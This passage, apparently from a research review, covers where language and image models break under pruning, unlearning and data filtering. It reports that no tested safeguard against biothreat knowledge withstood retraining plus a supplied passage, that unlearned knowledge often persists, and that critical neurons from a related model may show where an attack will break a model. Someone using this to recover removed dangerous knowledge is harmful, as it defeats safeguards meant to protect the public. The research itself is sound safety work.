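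O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering on a larger scale in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens after removing the 8% to 9% of documents that contained terms linked to biological threats. The filtered models substantially resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of related text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. Retraining on unrelated encyclopaedia text gave them none of the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles internal signals somewhat like RMU.

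Filtering training data removes knowledge but not the ability to use it. Models trained on filtered data could still answer questions about biological threats when O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods complement each other. No defence they tried withstood retraining combined with such a passage.

O'Brien and colleagues also showed that a score near 25% on WMDP, the usual sign of successful unlearning, needs careful interpretation. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions. A model with no relevant knowledge could therefore score well above chance, and one that falls to 25% may have lost a guessing strategy as well as its knowledge. They dropped the questions that models could answer from the options alone.

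### Lost access and lost knowledge

When a score falls suddenly during unlearning, the model has usually lost access to knowledge it still holds. For knowledge from original training, fast relearning and the recovery of facts that were not retaught both suggest this. Knowledge can also be lost entirely. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) recorded both kinds of loss in the same networks.

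Researchers trained small transformers on an artificial language with four levels of grammar, in which every symbol could be written in six equivalent ways. They then continued training on text that used only three of the six, without penalising the other three. At first the model chose the dropped forms about half the time in its own output, but that share soon fell to nearly zero. When a dropped form appeared in the prompt, however, the model still treated it as equivalent to the others and predicted what followed about as well as possible. That ability faded only after orders of magnitude more training.

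Suppression and real forgetting have different causes. The training data push the output steadily in one direction, so the number of steps needed to suppress it is proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate (the size of each step). The internal representations decay through random errors in the updates, which partly cancel, so the number of steps needed for real forgetting is proportional to 1/η². Cutting the learning rate to a third should therefore make suppression three times slower and real forgetting nine times slower. Luo and colleagues' measurements at three learning rates fit both rules. When they added a term that held the weights near their original values, suppression went ahead as before, but the model could keep the knowledge indefinitely.

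They saw the same sequence in a model trained on English and French and then on English alone. It stopped writing French well before the hundredth step, but its internal signals still distinguished real French sentences from shuffled ones until some point after that step. The model recovered French immediately if French text returned to the training data before this internal distinction was lost, but relearned it much more slowly if the text returned afterwards. The evidence is weaker for larger models, because similar experiments on code formatting showed the two stages only in some cases. These experiments also used training on narrower data, which is gentler than methods designed to make a model forget.

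In these experiments, the model's use of the dropped forms collapsed to nearly zero before the model lost its knowledge of them. The output score was already too low to show this second loss, which appeared only in the internal measurements, the predictions from prompts that contained the dropped material, and the slower relearning.

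## Can the breaking point be predicted?

Researchers can forecast fairly well how a large image classifier's error will grow as they prune and retrain it, if they have already pruned smaller classifiers of the same design. For large language models, some signals are promising, but no method has yet been shown to work on models that weren't used to develop it. Percolation theory predicts specific breaking points, but they are usually far too high.

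### Percolation's numbers against the measurements

The table compares the point at which a network should lose its last connections with the point at which it actually fails. None of the papers makes this comparison, and the values in the middle column are new calculations. For the layered networks, they use Devlin and Sanders's path-survival formula and give the share removed at which the chance of a path falls to one half.

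| Network and damage | Predicted disconnection | Actual failure |
|---|---|---|
| Digit classifiers, 50 to 200 neurons wide, random neurons | 96% to 99% | 60% to 83%, depending on training |
| Hopfield memory, 10,000 neurons, load of 0.05, random connections | 99.99% | 77.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, random neurons | 99.9% for a plain stack of similar size | mathematics by 3.5%, all four tests by 12% |

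Pan and colleagues varied the depth of the digit classifiers from two to five layers. For a network 50 neurons wide, the formula predicts that the path breaks only when one or two neurons per layer remain, but the measured boundary was 60% removal, which leaves 20 per layer. The formula also does not account for training, which moved the boundary from 60% to 83%.

The gap depends partly on what counts as failure, since the 60% boundary comes from the loss and accuracy falls to chance only after further damage. But the predictions are too high in every row because a plain layered network can't work without a path from input to output. Disconnection therefore sets an upper limit on how much damage the network can survive, though this limit is of little practical use.

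One could repair the formula by requiring more than one surviving neuron per layer. If it required 20 out of 50, it would give a breaking point of about 60%. But the 20 would come from the experiment, so the formula would no longer predict anything.

The classifiers in *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks Pruning* collapsed with about 1% of their weights left. Random graph theory gives a rough estimate of this breaking point. Each neuron needs about one onward link, so the critical share of remaining weights is one divided by the layer's width. That would be 1% for layers of 100 neurons and 0.1% for layers of 1,000. The article doesn't state the widths, so the estimate can't be checked against the observed collapse. The estimate also assumes random deletion, whereas the experimenters removed the smallest weights and retrained after each step.

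Percolation does better with layer collapse, where disconnection is itself the failure.

### Where a model settles on its answer

Shi and colleagues base their forecast on what the layers compute. They looked for the depth at which a language model first favours the right option in a multiple-choice question, and asked whether that depth indicates how many layers the model can lose. The procedure was:

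1. Run the questions through the intact model. At each layer, apply the model's final rescaling and output step to the signal, as if the model ended there, and read off a score for every option.
2. Use these scores to calculate the decision margin at each layer, which is the right option's average lead over the strongest wrong one.
3. Find the transition point, the layer where the margin turns positive and stays positive.
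4. Delete the layer that changes its input least, measured by the angle between input and output. Test the model, recalculate the angles and repeat. If this leads to a rapid collapse, restart from the best pruned model so far.

In the intact models, the margin stays negative through the early layers and then rises sharply.

| Model | Layers | Transition point | Layers after it |
|---|---|---|---|
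| Llama3-8B | 32 | 18 | 14 (44%) |
| Llama2-7B | 32 | 19 | 13 (41%) |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 30 | 6 (17%) |

Greedy deletion first removed the layers after the transition point, and accuracy collapsed when it reached the earlier ones. Qwen3-4B, which has the fewest layers to spare, collapsed at the lowest pruning level. Across all model-task pairs, the correlation between the transition layer and the critical pruning fraction was −0.96 (p < 0.001).

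That p-value is too low because the pairs aren't independent. They come from three models, two of which have almost the same transition point, so the correlation mostly reflects the difference between Qwen and the two Llamas. With only three independent points, a correlation of −0.96 would have a p-value of about 0.18. Shi and colleagues call the result "strong preliminary evidence", and they did not use it to forecast the threshold of a new model.

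Counting the layers after the transition would slightly overestimate how many can be removed. Llama3-8B has 14 such layers, but it had already collapsed with 12 layers removed, although fine-tuning could still partly restore its performance.

Deleting single layers from Llama3-8B gives mixed support for the idea that everything before the transition is fragile:

| Task | Without layer 16 | Without layer 17 | Without layer 19 |
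|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 68.5% | 47.4% | 71.9% |
| Harder science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 82.8% | 72.3% | 82.7% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 64.4% | 57.0% | 64.7% |
| Physical common sense (PIQA) | 80.3% | 80.6% | 79.9% |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 77.9% | 81.2% | 81.0% |

Layer 17, just before the transition, matters a great deal for the first three tasks and not at all for the last two. Removing layer 16, which also comes before the transition, does little harm. This suggests a bottleneck around layer 17 for some tasks. A separate test with random noise fits the broader claim better, since small amounts of noise in the early layers reduced the margin considerably, while the later layers tolerated more.

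The method requires questions with a fixed set of options and known answers, so it doesn't apply to written reasoning. The model must also be able to do the task. On HellaSwag, the intact Llama2-7B never reached a positive margin in this test, so there was no transition point to use.

### Scaling laws for pruning

Rosenfeld, Frankle and colleagues made the best-tested forecast, which is also one of the oldest, in *On the Predictability of Pruning Across Scales* (2020). In each round, they removed the smallest 20% of an image classifier's remaining weights, reset the others to their values from early in training, and retrained the network. Ten rounds leave 11% of the weights and twenty leave about 1%.

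The error stayed nearly flat at first, then rose as a power of the share of weights remaining, and finally levelled off when the network was ruined. One formula covers all three parts:

error = e₀ × [(d² + a²) / (d² + b²)]^(γ/2), where a = b × (e₁/e₀)^(1/γ)

Here d is the share of weights remaining, e₀ the error of the unpruned network, e₁ the error of a ruined one, and γ the steepness of the rise. The flat part ends near d = a, and the error levels off near d = b. Suppose e₀ is 5%, e₁ is 80%, γ is 1 and b is 0.1%, which makes a 1.6%. These invented values give:

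| Weights removed | Error |
|---|---|
| 90% | 5.1% |
| 98.4% | 7.1% |
| 99.6% | 20% |
| 99.9% | 57% |

The formula is smooth everywhere and predicts where the curve bends, though on an ordinary graph the curve would look like a cliff at the right-hand edge.

To cover a whole family of networks, Rosenfeld and colleagues replaced d with this product:

depth^φ × width^ψ × d

Once pruning begins to do harm, networks with the same product have about the same error, even if one is wide and very sparse and the other narrow and dense. The law used five fitted constants and each network's unpruned error to estimate the error of 4,301 pruned networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Its estimates had a typical spread of just under 6% of the true error, compared with a spread of 3.4% from repeating the same experiment with different random starts.

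To test the law's predictions, they also fitted it to four small networks and applied it to all the larger ones. This worked on CIFAR-10, with an average deviation below 7%. On ImageNet, extrapolation was unstable because light pruning often improved accuracy slightly, which the law doesn't allow for.

The law is less useful near total failure. The data excluded networks that had become disconnected or did no better than chance. In some of the additional tests, repeated runs differed most at very low densities, so an average forecast is least reliable for an individual network where it would be most useful. The law also describes networks that were fully retrained after every cut, which is rare for large language models, so it doesn't cover the collapses that follow one-shot pruning.

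### A threshold from the network's own signals

Mehmood, Koltcov and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Pruning as a Phase Transition*, tried to find the threshold without any test of accuracy. Their damage differs from ordinary pruning because it depends on the input. Any neuron whose signal is smaller than a cutoff τ has that signal set to zero, and the weights stay in place. From the signals they calculate a quantity modelled on free energy in physics:

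F = ln(Σ/Σ₀) − (1/τ) × ln(M/N)

M/N is the share of signals that survive the cutoff, and Σ/Σ₀ is the share of the signals' total size that survives. The earliest peak, valley or bend in F as τ rises is supposed to mark the critical threshold. A faster version applies the cutoffs to signals recorded once from the intact network, so it doesn't require damaging the network.

They tested ten architectures on two datasets each. The figures below are shares of signals removed.

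| Network and dataset | Feature in the free-energy curve | Accuracy starts to fall |
|---|---|---|
| Plain layered network, CIFAR-10 | 15% | 32% to 40% |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | 12% | 21% |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 52% | 66% |
| LSTM (an older text model), news topics | 32% | 32% |
| GPT-2, news topics | 46%, then 75% | 75% |
| GPT-2, restaurant and shop reviews | about 46% | 46% |

An early warning is safe but can waste more than half of the available savings, as with the plain layered network. GPT-2 is a bigger problem because the feature that gives the right warning depends on the dataset. On news topics, accuracy did not change at the valley at 46% but collapsed at the peak at 75%. On reviews, the valley was the right warning. Mehmood and colleagues accept that the relevant feature varies, but this means a user has to measure accuracy to know which one to trust. In ResNet-18,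 the warning came late, since accuracy began to decline at cutoffs of 0.20 to 0.30 and the free energy peaked at 0.30 to 0.33 on one dataset and 0.42 on the other.

The formula also pools the signals of all layers, although how they are distributed across layers can decide whether a network survives. In *Scalpel and Brush*, Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues (2026) let an AI agent choose which MLP neurons to remove from a mathematics model with 1.5 billion weights. The agent removed 12.5% to 15% of them with almost no loss in how closely the answers matched the reference notation. Standard pruning that took an equal share from every layer failed the same quality limit at every level they tried. The agent's largest removal reduced the number of correct solutions, which would fit a critical share, but Koltcov and colleagues point out that this doesn't prove one exists because the removals differed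 in which neurons they took as well as in how many.

### Signs that come before the fall

A useful warning sign has to change before performance drops. The surge in weight changes reported in *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks Pruning* doesn't clearly do this, because it peaked in the same region where performance collapsed. The surge also depends on retraining, so it wouldn't appear with a method such as Wanda, which doesn't change the surviving weights.

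The sign changes that Liu and colleagues found in VGG16's signals have a similar limitation. Few signals had changed sign at 94% sparsity, when the network still worked, but many had at 99.5%, when it no longer did. The researchers took no measurements in between, so the changes could have started before accuracy dropped or at the same time.

*Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression* (2026) describes a more promising sign. It identifies the coordinates inside the intact model that rank highly for one capability alone, then tracks what share of them remains prominent after pruning. This share falls smoothly from the first removals, while the loss is still flat. The capability fails abruptly when the share drops below a critical value, which was between 0.04 and 0.10 for Gemma models and between 0.13 and 0.23 for Qwen models. If those ranges hold, measuring one Gemma model could help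 estimate when another will fail. However, the ranges are wide, and the evidence comes from only three models.

Something similar happens when researchers remove a language model's stored intermediate results instead of its components. The model caches these results for each token it reads, and deleting some of them saves memory. *Understanding the Physics of Key-Value Cache Compression for LLMs through Attention Dynamics* (2026) found that probes, simple classifiers that read the model's internal signals, can get worse early, while the written answers hold steady until about 90% compression and then worsen sharply. The paper's explanation, which resembles percolation, is that the model keeps working as long as at least one route to the evidence survives.

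Some internal measurements give no warning. Shi and colleagues compared a collapsed Llama3-8B, with half its layers removed, to the intact model. Averaged over the text, the signals in the collapsed model's last layer most resembled those in layer 24 of the original, so the model looked healthy by this measure. At the token where the model has to choose an option, they resembled those in layer 9, so monitoring only the average would have missed the failure.

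### Crossing the edge to find it

Liu and colleagues believe that pruning methods can't identify the limit before crossing it, so BRIDGE prunes past it. Their test looks for a drop in accuracy at least half a point larger than the previous drop. This requires the accuracy at the next sparsity level, so the test can detect the limit only after the network has passed it. The result also depends on the spacing of the levels. On a smooth curve, halving the spacing reduces the difference between successive drops to about a quarter, so with finer measurements the apparent sudden drop could move or disappear.

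Pruning a network past its breaking point does little harm because engineers work on a copy. If they can tell a working model from a broken one, and performance doesn't recover as they remove more, they can halve the uncertain range with each test. Seven tests then locate the threshold to within one percentage point. The search takes little time when each test lasts minutes, but much more time and computation when each one requires retraining. The result holds only for that model, task and order of removal, so a way to predict the threshold without this search would still be valuable.

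*Capability-Guided Compression* (Gupta, 2026) proposes estimating a breaking point for each component before compression begins. It attributes sudden failures to methods that decide how much to remove without considering what each component does.

### Which forecasts can be trusted, and for what?

The table ranks predictors of the breaking point under pruning by how well the evidence supports them. The predictors that need the least information are not the most reliable.

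| Predictor | What it needs | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling law | Pruned and retrained networks of the same family | Thousands of image classifiers; extrapolation worked on CIFAR-10 but not ImageNet |
| Free energy | Signals from the intact network | Ten architectures; often early, sometimes late or ambiguous |
| Decision margin | The intact model and questions with known answers | Three language models, none held back for testing |
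| Share of capability coordinates retained | The pruned model's internals and a critical value from a related model | Three language models; preliminary |
| Path survival | Width and depth | Far too high wherever something other than disconnection causes the failure |

The decision margin would probably be the most useful of these for language models if its forecasts were accurate on twenty or thirty new models. That test would take fairly little compute, since each forecast requires only a run of the intact model.

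For unlearning, the best-supported forecasts are about timing. Luo's group showed how suppression and real forgetting slow down at lower learning rates, so timing one run would make it possible to estimate the timing at other rates. The group checked this at only three rates, in small networks. The theory behind negative preference optimisation predicts how fast the weights drift, but not how much drift a model can undergo before it fails. *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* gives a condition for unstable updates, which is closer to a warning of collapse, but it doesn't give the step at which a model stops being useful. None of these methods can be used to predict, from the model's answers alone, how quickly a lost skill will return.

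Among types of weight corruption, small errors spread over many weights have the most predictable effects. *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression* estimates how much rounding raises the loss with a second-order formula, which combines how far the weights move with how sharply the loss curves around their original values. The estimate's median error was 2.5% when each channel's weights were rounded to 8 bits, 24% at 4 bits and 54% at 3 bits. A formula based on the loss near the original weights becomes unreliable as the damage grows, so it's a poor way to predict where a network will fail abruptly.

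Random faults in single components call for a different calculation, which depends on how many neurons are critical and whether they can replace one another. Suppose a model has four critical neurons and loses neurons one at a time in random order. If losing any one of the four is fatal, the model fails on average after losing 20% of its neurons. If the four back one another up, as they seem to in Llama-3.2-1B, the last of them is lost on average at 80%, long after general damage has ruined the model. So far, researchers have identified critical neurons and tested whether they can replace one another only by silencing them.

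A list of critical components from a closely related model may be the best available predictor of where a deliberate attack will break a model. Qin's group found seven such neurons in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and removing the same seven from Llama-3-70B ruined that model too, without a new search.
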